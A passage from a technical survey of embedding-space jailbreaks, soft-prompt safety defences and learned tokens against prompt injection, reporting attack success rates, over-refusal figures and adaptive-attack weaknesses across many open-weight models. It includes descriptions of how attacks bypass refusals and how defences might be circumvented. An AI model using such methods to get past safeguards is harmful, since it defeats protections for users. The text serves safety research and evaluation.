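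The scorer also doesn't explain the whole gap between the studies. In the 2026 rerun on Llama 2, the soft prompt scored 40.6% under keyword scoring. The original experiments, on the same model and requests, gave 53.8% to 68.5% when one reply was counted and 89.4% to 100% when any reply could count as a success. The rerun scored one final reply per request, and the two teams may also have set up the model differently.

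Such differences can be large. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one text attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable set-ups. The success rate varied from 71% to 85% depending on details such as how the conversation was formatted and the numerical precision of the weights. It fell to 47% without a system message, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The team, which includes Schwinn, also compared two widely used judges on more than 5 million replies. The attack success rates measured by the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

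### Results on newer models

The 2024 soft-prompt attack also works on several newer models, though less uniformly than the original scores suggest. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) tested it on six chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench. They generated 20 replies per request and counted the request as a success if any reply was harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the replies, and the researchers read every one it marked as unsafe. They compared the attack with plain requests and with their own method, which adds random noise to the request's embeddings and tries again until a harmful reply appears.

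| Model | No attack | Soft prompt | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13% | 95% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% | 100% |
| GLM-4 9B | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 70% | 100% |

The soft prompt's average of 81% combines models that behaved very differently without the attack. Three of the models rarely answered the plain requests, and the attack had a large effect on them. SmolLM3 and Mistral already answered nearly all the plain requests, so success on those two is not evidence that the attack broke refusals. The attack lowered Mistral's rate from 99% to 70%, perhaps because the added vectors disrupted answers it would otherwise have given. The test also used only 100 requests, so a measured rate of 58% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 68%.

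The noise results suggest that breaking refusals doesn't always require optimisation. On Llama 3.1, noise succeeded on every request within 16 tries, while sampling 20 ordinary replies per request succeeded on only 8%, so repeated sampling alone can't explain the result. The 100% for Qwen2.5 is less comparable with the other columns, because seven requests needed more than 20 tries and one took 160. Within 20 tries, noise succeeded on 93% of requests to Qwen2.5, slightly fewer than the soft prompt.

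The comparison also depends on what counts as harmful. Dubey and colleagues list eight cases in which only noise produced an unsafe reply. Seven involve medical treatment plans or a program that recommends investments, and the eighth is a pornographic story. Many people would consider these much less dangerous than instructions for violence, although the method also succeeded on requests for such instructions.

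*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results from an embedding-space attack. The team tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights and scored replies with StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Harmful forms of fine-tuning reached average scores of 0.76 to 0.84. For models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the embedding-space attack raised harmfulness only mildly in comparison. The team searched 40 configurations of each fine-tuning attack for each model. They used a single fixed configuration of the embedding-space attack because each run took a lot of compute, so a tuned version might do better.

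### Model size

The models in these embedding-space experiments have at most 9 billion weights, so it is hard to predict results on the largest open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues also tested models with 32 and 70 billion weights and found them about as vulnerable as their 8-billion-weight counterparts. Those tests used only fine-tuning, so they are indirect evidence about attacks on input vectors.

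Comparisons among small models can also mislead, because a less capable model can get a lower harmfulness score without being better protected. Under attack, the base version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-weight version. The two models refused about equally often, in 12% and 10% of cases respectively. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

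However, low capability doesn't explain every low score. The soft prompt produced harmful replies to only 18.1% of AdvBench requests on the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2, but the attack on the request's own vectors reached 75.6% with the same model and judges. So the model could write replies that the judges considered harmful, but the soft prompt usually failed to elicit them.

### Counting the best of many attempts

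If the scorer makes mistakes, allowing many attempts inflates the success rate, because each reply is another chance to count a failure as a success. With JADES's false-positive rate of 5.8% and 20 attempts per request, an attack that never worked would appear to succeed on about 70% of requests (1 − 0.942²⁰), if the errors were independent. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend separating results based on one attempt from those based on many, and checking the successes by hand. Dubey and colleagues reduced this risk by reading the replies marked as unsafe. The cumulative scores from 2024 have no comparable protection, since they depend on keywords.

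Even with a perfect scorer, the cumulative rate and the single-reply success rate measure different things. An attacker with a downloaded model can try as often as they like, so the cumulative rate is a reasonable measure of what a patient attacker could get, provided they can recognise a good answer. That is easy for a harassing message but much harder for technical instructions that they don't understand. The single-reply rate better reflects how reliably a set of vectors removes refusals.

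### Whether the answers would be useful

Judge models measure real harm more closely than keyword matching does, but they don't check whether the content is correct. Li and colleagues used judges that had to decide whether a reply contained actionable harmful information, even in part. A detailed, confident answer with a crucial mistake could pass that test and also score highly on StrongREJECT.

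Breaking refusals can also damage a model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B for the highest harmfulness score, with no limit on the loss of ability, its accuracy on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. They therefore counted only attacks that preserved most of a model's test performance. An embedding-space attack leaves the weights unchanged, so the model regains its normal abilities once the altered vectors are removed. The vectors could still make its answers worse while they are in the input. This is because Chen and colleagues used attack-free examples to protect ordinary answers, and an attack trained only to produce an agreeable opening lacks them.

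## Experiments that use learned prompts to strengthen refusals

In these experiments, the operator of a model adds the learned vectors to its input, and the attacker is a user who can only type text. Someone who ran the model themselves could leave the vectors out. The weights again stay fixed, and the operator must also keep the model useful for harmless requests.

### Moving requests towards or away from refusal

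Many operators start each conversation with a written safety prompt that tells the model to be helpful but avoid harmful content. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured how three such prompts affect eight chat models from 2023 with about 7 billion weights each. They generated 100 pairs of questions, each with a harmful and a harmless question that share a verb, such as how to capture a person and how to capture moments with a camera.

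The written prompts reduced harmful answers, but they also caused over-refusal. With its official safety prompt, Llama 2 refused 21% of the harmless questions at least once in 20 tries, compared with 4% without the prompt. In the models' activations, harmful and harmless questions were already easy to tell apart without a safety prompt, and adding one barely changed that. The prompts instead pushed both kinds of question towards refusal.

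The team's method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), trains a soft prompt to push the two kinds in opposite directions. It first needs a refusal direction, which is a direction in the activations along which refused and answered requests separate:

1. Take the activation x at the last input position in the top layer, from which the model predicts the first token of its reply.
2. Reduce x to four numbers, its coordinates along the four directions in which the activations for the 200 questions vary most.
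3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from these four numbers how often the model refuses. Its output before conversion to a probability is a refusal score f(x), and its coefficients give the refusal direction.

The soft prompt starts as the embeddings of a written safety prompt. Write x₀ for the activation with the written prompt, x_P for the activation with the learned one, and d = f(x_P) − f(x₀) for the change in refusal score. The main part of the loss is:

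harmful request: −log σ(d)
harmless request: −log(1 − σ(d))

Here σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d). At the start of training d is 0, and both losses are 0.69. If the prompt raises the refusal score by 2, the loss falls to 0.13 for a harmful request and rises to 2.13 for a harmless one. A second term has the same form but uses a regression that predicts whether a request is harmful. A third term penalises changes to the activation outside the four chosen directions, where most of the information needed for a good answer is found.

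Unlike the objective in ordinary prompt tuning, this one contains no target reply. The 200 questions are enough because each gives a direct signal about where its activation should go. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues also trained soft prompts on replies to the same questions, using the standard prompt-tuning loss plus a term that lowers the probability of bad replies.

The table gives averages over the eight models, with Llama 2's safety prompt as the starting point. The first three rows show the share of harmful requests that the models answered. MaliciousInstruct is a set of 100 harmful questions, and the AdvBench rows use the first 100 requests in AdvBench. GCG, from 2023, is a suffix search like nanoGCG. The last row shows how often a judge model preferred the models' replies to those of an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions.

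| Test | No prompt | Written prompt | Prompt tuning | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 46.9% | 9.8% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| AdvBench | 49.4% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| AdvBench with GCG suffixes | 54.1% | 13.3% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 65.9% | 62.5% | 56.3% | 63.5% |

On these tests, the prompt learned by DRO was safer than the written prompt it started from, and it also refused fewer of 100 new harmless questions (2.0%, down from 7.1%). Removing the third term of the loss lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 52.6%, which supports the idea that this penalty preserves the quality of ordinary answers.

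DRO's benefit varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. On AdvBench, nearly four fifths of its improvement over the written prompt came from one model, the first version of Mistral 7B Instruct, which answered 62% of the requests with the written prompt and 6% with DRO. Llama 2 and Code Llama could not improve because they already answered none of the requests with the written prompt. Most of the total reduction in answered requests also came from the written prompt, which requires no training.

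Prompt tuning on example replies could even make a model less safe. Llama 2 answered none of the requests with GCG suffixes when it had the written prompt, but 27% of them after prompt tuning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that ordinary prompt tuning generalises poorly from such a small set of examples. The GCG results are weak evidence about determined attackers because none of the suffixes targeted the learned prompt. The suffixes came from other researchers, were optimised for Llama 2 and were reused on all eight models.

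The trained vectors stayed close to where they began. Of the 24 learned prompts that the team projected onto their nearest tokens, 18 matched the original safety prompt exactly and the other six differed slightly. A soft prompt can evidently change refusals without moving far from ordinary text. By contrast, the vectors that Chen and colleagues trained to defend against injected instructions were very large.

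### Subtracting an unsafe prompt

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, train two soft prompts for each model. One makes it refuse harmful requests, and the other makes it comply with them. At every step of a reply, the software runs the model once with each prompt and combines the two scores for each possible next token:

final score = score with safe prompt − 0.5 × score with opposite prompt

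Suppose that the reply could begin with "Sorry" or "Sure". With the safe prompt alone, their scores are 2 and 2.5, so the model would pick "Sorry" with a probability of only 38%. With the opposite prompt, the scores are 0 and 4. Subtracting half of these from the first pair gives 2 and 0.5, which raises the probability of "Sorry" to 82%. The opposite prompt gives high scores to tokens that lead towards a harmful answer, so the subtraction makes those tokens less likely.

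The training data consists of 200 generated instructions, half of them harmful, with three replies to each. The loss for the safe prompt is a sum of three terms:

- −log p for the tokens of refusals to harmful instructions
- −log(1 − p) for the tokens of replies that comply with harmful instructions
- −log p for the tokens of replies to harmless instructions

The first and third terms are ordinary prompt tuning. The second increases the loss as a compliant reply becomes more likely. For the opposite prompt, the first two terms swap data, while the third stays the same so that the model still handles harmless instructions normally. Training takes under three minutes per model on one data-centre GPU.

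Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on 100 requests from each of five harmful sets, with ChatGPT as the judge. On average, 71.4% of replies were harmless with a written safety prompt, 84.4% with an earlier method that subtracts the scores for a written opposite prompt, and 92.4% with the new method. The gains were largest for models with little or no safety training. The share of harmless replies rose from 41.6% to 75.6% for Bloom 7B, but only from 92.2% to 97.2% for Vicuna 13B.

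The safe prompt mattered much more than the opposite prompt for an uncensored version of Llama 3. On AdvBench, the model gave harmless replies 98% of the time with both learned prompts, 97% when the opposite prompt was replaced with no prompt, and only 23% when the safe prompt was. The opposite prompt mattered more for an uncensored Llama 2 than it did for Llama 3. On one set of harmful questions, Llama 2's rate was 95% with both learned prompts and 68% without the opposite one.

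The method roughly doubles the computation for each reply, because the model has to process two inputs. Its effect on usefulness is less certain. On 100 AlpacaEval instructions, the win rate barely changed for the two uncensored Llama models and fell from 92% to 85% for Guanaco 7B, though with so few instructions that drop could be due to chance. The truthfulness of answers also hardly changed. Neither test was designed to detect over-refusal, so it is unclear how often the method blocks harmless requests that sound dangerous.

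The defence raised Mistral 7B's share of harmless replies from 21% to 75% against one well-known written jailbreak and from 44% to 96% against another. Both jailbreaks were fixed texts that predate the defence. Zhao and colleagues describe the opposite prompt as a jailbreak in embedding space, and suggest that the defence also helps against written jailbreaks because it subtracts that prompt's effect. An operator who uses this defence therefore has to store a working attack on the same model and keep it from leaking.

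### The drop at the first generated token

Both methods predate the spread of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Yang, Yu and colleagues (*First Token Matters*, 2026) investigated why such models often comply with harmful requests that similar chat models refuse. They studied three models that DeepSeek made in 2025 by training existing Llama and Qwen models on reasoning from its larger R1 model. They call these models R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B, after their size in billions of weights, and compared each with an ordinary chat model from the same family.

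To follow refusal through a reply, the team switched off 200 attention heads that contribute to refusals in the chat model, and recorded how the activations changed in each layer. This gave one refusal direction v per layer. The refusal signal at position t is the average over the L layers of how far the activation h points along that direction:

S_t = (1/L) Σ h_t · v

While the models processed a harmful request, the reasoning model's signal stayed fairly close to the chat model's. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's signal fell sharply while the chat model's remained strong. Yang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the reasoning model detected the danger but failed to turn that detection into a refusal.

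They tested this interpretation by intervening at that first position, which clearly affected the rest of the reply. On requests from StrongREJECT, with the classifier Llama Guard 3 as judge, R1-8B gave harmful replies 37.4% of the time. The rate fell to 4.5% when they forced its reasoning to begin with the word "Safety", and to 7.4% when they instead added the refusal direction to the activations at the first generated token. For R1-7B, the same interventions reduced the rate from 49.2% to 20.1% and 15.0% respectively.

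*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) provides independent evidence that the opening of a reply affects whether the reply is harmful. The researchers tested a version of Olmo 3 7B without chat training on 200 unsafe requests, giving it short openings to continue from. Two versions of "Okay" that differed only in punctuation and whitespace led to harmful replies in 42.4% and 0.2% of cases.

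The evidence that the drop itself causes unsafe replies is weaker. From the last token of the input to the first token of the reply, the gap between the chat model's signal and the reasoning model's widened by 189% of the average signal size for R1-8B but by only 20% for R1-7B, even though R1-7B was less safe. R1-7B comes from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5, however, so its comparison model is a looser match. R1-8B's signal also dropped on harmless requests, and nearly all sampled replies to harmful requests began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", including those in which the model later refused. An intervention at the first token can therefore prevent harmful replies even if the drop isn't their main cause.

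### SafeToken, a single vector after the request

Yang and colleagues then trained one vector, which they call SafeToken, to be inserted directly after the user's request, where the model begins its reasoning. They used the prompt-tuning loss, with a chain of thought followed by an answer as the target.

The vector starts as the embedding of the word "Safety". The 1,000 training examples follow the set-up of STAR-1, a fine-tuning method that teaches models to reason about safety policies before answering. Training takes minutes on one graphics processor.

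Each cell in the table gives the result without SafeToken, then with it. The first four rows show harmful replies. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests wrapped in role-play and other disguises. XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless requests that sound like harmful ones. MMLU tests general knowledge, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Test | R1-8B | R1-7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
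| StrongREJECT | 37.3% → 2.2% | 49.2% → 4.8% | 5.8% → 0.0% |
| AdvBench | 35.0% → 0.6% | 50.3% → 2.5% | 1.2% → 0.0% |
| GCG suffixes | 62.0% → 25.3% | 64.5% → 16.0% | 43.5% → 8.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 50.8% → 23.2% | 52.7% → 24.9% | 39.8% → 16.4% |
| XSTest over-refusal | 5.2% → 11.6% | 13.2% → 37.2% | 1.6% → 11.2% |
| MMLU score | 69.9 → 66.0 | 63.5 → 61.6 | 82.8 → 78.5 |
| AIME 2024 score | 40.0 → 26.7 | 46.7 → 53.3 | 40.0 → 43.3 |

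SafeToken nearly eliminated harmful replies to plain requests, but jailbreaks still worked fairly often. On R1-8B, GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time, the same rate as when the team made the model begin its reasoning with a written safety sentence. The learned vector did do better than the sentence on plain requests, and it caused half as much over-refusal. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks act earlier, by disguising the harm while the model reads the request, which leaves no warning signal for the vector to preserve.

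The fall in R1-8B's AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 26.7 is weak evidence of a loss of mathematical ability. The test has 30 problems, so the fall corresponds to four fewer correct answers, and the other two models improved slightly. The fall on MMLU is better evidence of a loss of ability because that test is much larger and all three models lost between 1.9 and 4.3 points.

Fine-tuning all the weights with STAR-1 protected better against jailbreaks than SafeToken did. On R1-8B, it reduced GCG's success rate to 3.8% and WildJailbreak's to 7.8%, but over-refusal rose to 25.2%. After the same fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B refused 44.8% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 11.2% with SafeToken. SafeToken's single vector of 4,096 numbers gives most of the benefit of full fine-tuning on plain harmful requests, with less over-refusal but less protection against jailbreaks.

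Combining defences doesn't always help. Another method, SafePath, fine-tunes a model to begin its reasoning with a fixed safety statement. Adding SafeToken to a version of R1-8B trained this way reduced the rate of harmful replies to AdvBench from 8.1% to 0.8%, but increased the rate on WildJailbreak from 0.8% to 11.3%.

### Why SafeToken fails at the front

When Yang and colleagues trained the vector to go at the start of the prompt instead, it gave no protection. R1-8B answered 41.9% of StrongREJECT requests harmfully, slightly more than without a defence. For R1-7B, the rate rose from 49.2% to 64.9%.

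This fits how attention works, since only a vector placed after the request can take in information from it. The model also computes the first generated token directly from SafeToken's position, whereas a vector at the front can influence that token only through attention, which is also spread over all the text in between.

Yang and colleagues' result doesn't show that a safety prefix has to come last. Zheng and colleagues' prefix worked when placed first, though it had one vector for every token of a written prompt and was trained to change the activation at the last input position. Yang and colleagues also used the same training settings for both positions, so a vector at the front might do better with settings chosen for that position.

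### Adjusting each request against a moderation score

The methods described so far use the same vectors for every request. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, instead change the embeddings of each request as it arrives. Their method resembles the attack by Li and colleagues but has the opposite aim. As in that attack, the token nearest to each altered vector was still the original one.

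The software first generates a reply of 128 tokens and sends it to OpenAI's moderation service. The service returns scores between 0 and 1 for 13 kinds of harm, such as violence and self-harm, and the method uses the highest. If that score is below 0.1, the software leaves the embeddings unchanged. Otherwise it adjusts them to try to lower the score.

It can't compute the gradient in the usual way because the moderation service is closed, and because working backwards through the generation of a whole reply would be too expensive. It estimates the gradient from replies alone. Write X for the request's embeddings, Φ(X) for the score of the resulting reply and U₁ to U_N for random nudges of the same shape as X. The estimate is:

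g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μU_i) − Φ(X)) / μ] × U_i

The small number μ sets the size of the nudges. The software multiplies each nudge by the change in score per unit of μ, so a nudge that lowers the score is reversed, and then averages the results. For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers, μ is 0.1 and the starting score is 0.60. The nudge (1, 2) raises the score to 0.62, a change of 0.2 per unit, and contributes (0.2, 0.4). The nudge (−1, 1) lowers it to 0.57, a change of −0.3 per unit, and contributes (0.3, −0.3). The average is (0.25, 0.05), so the software should mainly reduce the first number. If the score changed linearly, the true gradient would be (0.27, −0.03), so the estimate from two nudges is close for the first number but has the wrong sign for the second.

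Saglam and Kalogerias base their estimates on eight nudges to embeddings that have well over a thousand numbers per token, so the estimates must be very rough. They scale each step to a fixed length, limit how far the embeddings can turn from their original direction, and take at most ten steps. Most models needed only one or two steps, which suggests that many different small changes lead to a safer reply.

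The table shows how many replies the moderation service flagged before and after, for 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak and 400 from HarmBench.

| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Average search time on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 17 → 0 | 16 → 0 | 12.1 s |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 28.3 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 → 0 | 17 → 0 | 12.2 s |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 126 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 12.4 s |
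| Gemma 3 1B | 278 → 59 | 42 → 14 | 21.1 s |

These zeros are much less impressive than they seem, because the method reports the same score that it optimises. The search continues until the moderation score is low, so a successful search produces an unflagged reply almost by definition. The experiment shows that a suitable change to the embeddings usually exists and is easy to find, but not that another judge would consider the replies safe. Some may be harmful in ways that the service misses, and the search would select for such replies as readily as for safe ones. The service also checked only the first 128 tokens.

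The comparison with other defences on Llama 3.1 has the same problem. The best of them, which steers the model's activations, left 85 flagged replies on WildJailbreak, but it had no access to the moderation score. A more revealing baseline would replace every flagged reply with a standard refusal, which would also leave none flagged. Unlike this baseline, the search may give the user a useful, harmless answer, but Saglam and Kalogerias did not measure how often it did.

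The check on harmless requests has a similar gap, because it can't detect over-refusal. Moderation scores did not rise for any model on 210 harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, but a needless refusal also gets a low score. The software leaves the embeddings unchanged when the first reply scores below 0.1, as most replies to these requests did, so the design should still limit over-refusal.

Another limit, seen with Gemma 3 1B, is that the method can only steer a model towards replies it can already give. Saglam and Kalogerias suspect that this small model had too little safety training or too few embedding dimensions. They also tried running the search in reverse to produce harmful replies, but it didn't work.

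### A learned suffix for image generators

Learned prompts can also make image generators draw something safer, though these models don't usually refuse in words. In *PromptGuard*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for each of four kinds of content: sexual, violent, political and disturbing. They append all four to every user's prompt. Their main model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, starts from random noise. At each step, guided by the vectors for the text, it predicts which part of the current image is noise and removes some of it.

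For the training data, the team generated unsafe images and edited each one into a safe version with the same layout. The loss for a harmful prompt then has two parts:

loss = (1 − λ) × error on the safe image − λ × error on the unsafe image

The error measures how badly the model predicts the noise in an image. Lowering the loss makes the model better at recovering the safe image and worse at recovering the unsafe one, and λ sets the balance between these two effects. For harmless prompts, the loss is the error on the original image.

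The average share of images that one safety classifier flagged as unsafe fell from 39.2% to 5.8%, and a second classifier gave almost the same result. Political content was the hardest to suppress, with 12.2% of images still unsafe. For harmless prompts, the CLIP score, a standard measure of how well images match their prompts, fell only slightly, from 26.5 to 26.0, and generation took no noticeable extra time. The score fell further at some settings, dropping to 22.3 for the political content vector with the largest λ tested.

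The vectors worked equally well on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses the same text encoder. New vectors trained for a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, were less effective. At the best setting, 23.5% of its images for sexual prompts were unsafe, compared with 51.0% without protection.

### Where over-refusal comes from

A safety prefix has to affect harmful requests more than harmless ones, which a constant push towards refusal doesn't do. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, the opening "I'm sorry" made Olmo 3 refuse safe and unsafe requests alike, including a question about stopping a Python process. SafeToken also uses the same vector for every request, so it can distinguish between requests only through the vector's interaction with the text before it. DRO trains for that distinction by giving harmful and harmless requests opposite targets. This probably explains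 why DRO reduced over-refusal while SafeToken increased it, although the two teams used different models and tests.

Research on fine-tuning suggests how training can teach the wrong distinction between harmful and harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to harmless phrases that accompany harmful requests in the training data. A model learns to refuse any request containing such a phrase. Zheng and colleagues' paired questions guard against this because the harmful and harmless question in each pair share a verb. When they replaced their harmful questions with AdvBench requests, which are worded as commands, DRO remained just as safe on MaliciousInstruct, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 63.5% to 59.0%. They think the prompt had partly learned the difference between questions and commands.

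The wording of the target replies may matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits refusals in fine-tuning data into a stock phrase and an explanation. Training on the stock phrases made models rely on superficial cues, while training only on the explanations reduced false refusals and kept safety similar. None of these five projects made that comparison for soft prompts. Reasoned replies do not always prevent over-refusal. STAR-1, which trains on reasoning about safety policies, still caused the most over-refusal on Qwen3.

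XSTest and the paired questions deliberately use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. An over-refusal rate of 11.6% on XSTest is therefore more informative about people whose legitimate questions often sound dangerous, such as security staff or nurses, than about ordinary users.

### Requirements and exposure to attack

All five methods need a way to insert vectors into the model. Four of them also need gradients, but only during training. Saglam and Kalogerias's method needs no gradients, but it needs a moderation service, and it has to generate several extra replies whenever the first one scores too high.

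| Defence | What the defender trains | Extra cost in use | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | One vector per token of a written safety prompt | None compared with the written prompt | GCG suffixes optimised for Llama 2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two soft prompts | About twice the computation | Two written jailbreaks |
| Yang and colleagues | One vector | One extra input position | GCG suffixes and WildJailbreak |
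| Saglam and Kalogerias | Nothing in advance | Often 10 to 30 seconds when a search is needed | WildJailbreak |
| Yuan and colleagues | One vector per kind of content | Almost none | Two attacks on image generators |

None of the five teams reports testing an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Yuan and colleagues came closest to testing a range of attacks, using prompts from two automated methods for evading image filters. The average share of unsafe images fell from 60.5% to 2.4% on these prompts, but one set was already public, and the team doesn't describe optimising the other against the learned vectors.

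An adaptive attacker could target Saglam and Kalogerias's defence by looking for harmful replies that the moderation service scores as safe. They could target SafeToken by running a suffix search on a copy of the model that includes the vector, so that the suffix counteracts it. GCG already succeeded on R1-8B in a quarter of cases without any reported adjustment of this kind, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often.

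## Learned tokens against prompt injection

A soft prompt is better suited to stopping prompt injection than to stopping jailbreaks, because the operator and the user both want the defence to work. For example, a user might ask a model to proofread a document in which someone else has planted an instruction. The attacker controls only that text, so they can't remove the operator's learned vectors or add their own. The training target is also simpler, because the right reply is whatever the model would have written without the planted instruction, whereas a defence against jailbreaks has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

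### The 2024 proposal

Operators often try to counter injections with a written sentence telling the model to ignore any instructions in the data. In *Soft Begging*, Ostermann, Baum and colleagues (2024) call this "begging" and say it rarely works. They propose putting a soft prompt in front of the input instead. Developers would train it on clean prompts paired with corrupted versions, so that the model responds to each corrupted prompt as it would to the clean one. They could train a separate soft prompt for each type of attack, then combine them or let a filter choose one.

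*Soft Begging* is an extended abstract that describes how researchers usually evaluate such defences but reports no experimental results for its own. Ostermann and colleagues assume that control through learned parameters is always more effective than control through text. Later experiments don't support this, since written attacks optimised against learned vectors still succeeded about half the time.

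### How DefensiveTokens work

Chen and colleagues tested a very similar idea in 2025. The model's provider trains a few vectors once and releases them with the model as special tokens, called DefensiveTokens. Each developer decides whether to put them in front of the input. Developers who trust their data can leave the tokens out, and the model then behaves exactly as it did before.

The loss is the same as in ordinary prompt tuning, so the main difference is the data. Prompt tuning usually adapts a model to one task, but here the user's instruction changes from example to example, so the vectors have to learn a general rule about which instructions to follow. The team used 51,000 examples and planted instructions in half of them, split evenly between two styles of attack. The undefended model wrote the target answers, so the vectors didn't also learn another writer's style, which would have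 lowered the quality of ordinary answers.

The team trained five vectors for each of four models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Falcon3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used five benchmarks:

- AlpacaFarm has 208 inputs with a planted command to print "Hacked!". The attack succeeds if the reply begins with that word.
- SEP has about 9,100 cases, each with a different planted instruction.
- TaskTracker has 31,000 cases and also varies where the instruction appears.
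- CyberSecEval2 has only 55 cases.
- InjecAgent has about 1,000 cases in which the model processes data from other software. The attack succeeds if the model calls a harmful tool.

The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four models. "Sandwich" is a written defence that repeats the user's instruction after the data. StruQ fine-tunes all the weights with the same loss and data as the learned vectors.

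| Test | No defence | Sandwich | Five learned vectors | StruQ, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 74.6% | 68.4% | 1.7% | 0% |
| SEP | 79.6% | 64.3% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| TaskTracker | 27.0% | 11.0% | 0.24% | 0.20% |
| CyberSecEval2 | 40.5% | 39.6% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| InjecAgent | 26.6% | 12.8% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, optimised attack | 95.2% | 99.8% | 48.8% | 28.8% |

Sandwich was the best of three text-based defences on TaskTracker, and the other two had average attack success rates above 20%. One of those two, TextGrad, automatically searches for a good defensive prompt. On Llama 3, it found a prompt that reduced the attack success rate on TaskTracker to 0.25%, but the model's win rate for answer quality on SEP fell from 50.0% to 1.1%. The learned vectors reduced answer quality far less, leaving the average win rate on AlpacaFarm across the four models almost unchanged.

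### An attacker who knows the vectors

The last row of the table comes from an adaptive attack. The attacker has the model's weights, the prompt format and the learned vectors, and uses GCG to search for a text suffix that makes the model print "Hacked". This is more access than most attackers would have against a company that keeps its weights private. The test is otherwise mild because it uses a search method from 2023 and a single short target.

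Results differed greatly between models. LoRA fine-tuning appears twice in the table below. SecAlign trains a model to prefer the answer to the user's instruction over the answer to the planted one.

| Model | No defence | Five learned vectors | StruQ, LoRA | StruQ, all weights | SecAlign, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 37.5% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 24.6% | 10.1% | 17.3% | 1.0% |
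| Falcon3 7B | 94.2% | 59.4% | 73.1% | 48.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.7% | 73.6% | 65.4% | 46.2% | 64.9% |

On the Llama models, changing the weights gave much better protection than adding vectors. On Falcon3, the vectors did better than both LoRA methods, but no defence brought the attack success rate much below 50%. Qwen2.5 with the vectors was also weak on InjecAgent, where attacks succeeded 15.8% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 5.5% after fine-tuning.

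Fine-tuning a model against prompt injection can make it less useful as an agent. In *PIArena* (2026), a model fine-tuned with SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, scored 0.19 for usefulness on the agent tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 0.52 for the undefended model. Chen and colleagues didn't measure usefulness on agent tasks, so it is unclear whether learned vectors also reduce it.

### Number, starting point and size

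One vector was enough for the Llama models, reducing the success rate of the written AlpacaFarm attacks on Llama 3.1 from 69.2% to 0.5%. On Falcon3, the same attacks succeeded 70.2% of the time with one vector, 4.8% with five and 0.5% with twenty. On Qwen2.5, the rates were 38.9% with one, 1.0% with five and 2.9% with twenty. Longer prompts sometimes reduced answer quality, and Chen and colleagues settled on five vectors for all four models.

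Starting the vectors from random values worked better than starting them from the embeddings of real text. Lester and colleagues found the opposite for small models in the original prompt-tuning experiments. With one vector on Llama 3.1, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time after a random start and 7.7% of the time when the vector started as the embedding of a space character. With twenty vectors, both a random start and a start from a written safety instruction reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the win rate was higher with the random start (29.0%, compared with 25.7%).

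Chen and colleagues think random vectors help because they are large. The finished vectors are more than a hundred times as large as those of real tokens, and Chen and colleagues take this as a hint that no real tokens could defend nearly as well.

However, most of that size comes from the starting values. Each number starts as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its absolute value averages about 0.8. The absolute values in a vector of 4,096 such numbers add up to about 3,270 before training, and training raises this by only about a third, to 4,332. The size of the finished vectors is therefore weak evidence that a good defence has to be so far from ordinary text. The vectors that started as a space also gave substantial protection, though with lower answer quality.

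The choice of training loss also mattered. Training five vectors with SecAlign's loss stopped every written attack on Llama 3.1 but lowered the win rate from 29.1% to 26.8%. With one vector, the win rate fell to 18.7%. LoRA with the same loss kept it at 27.5%, so a few vectors may be too limited to learn this harder objective without making answers worse.

### Why these tokens belong at the start

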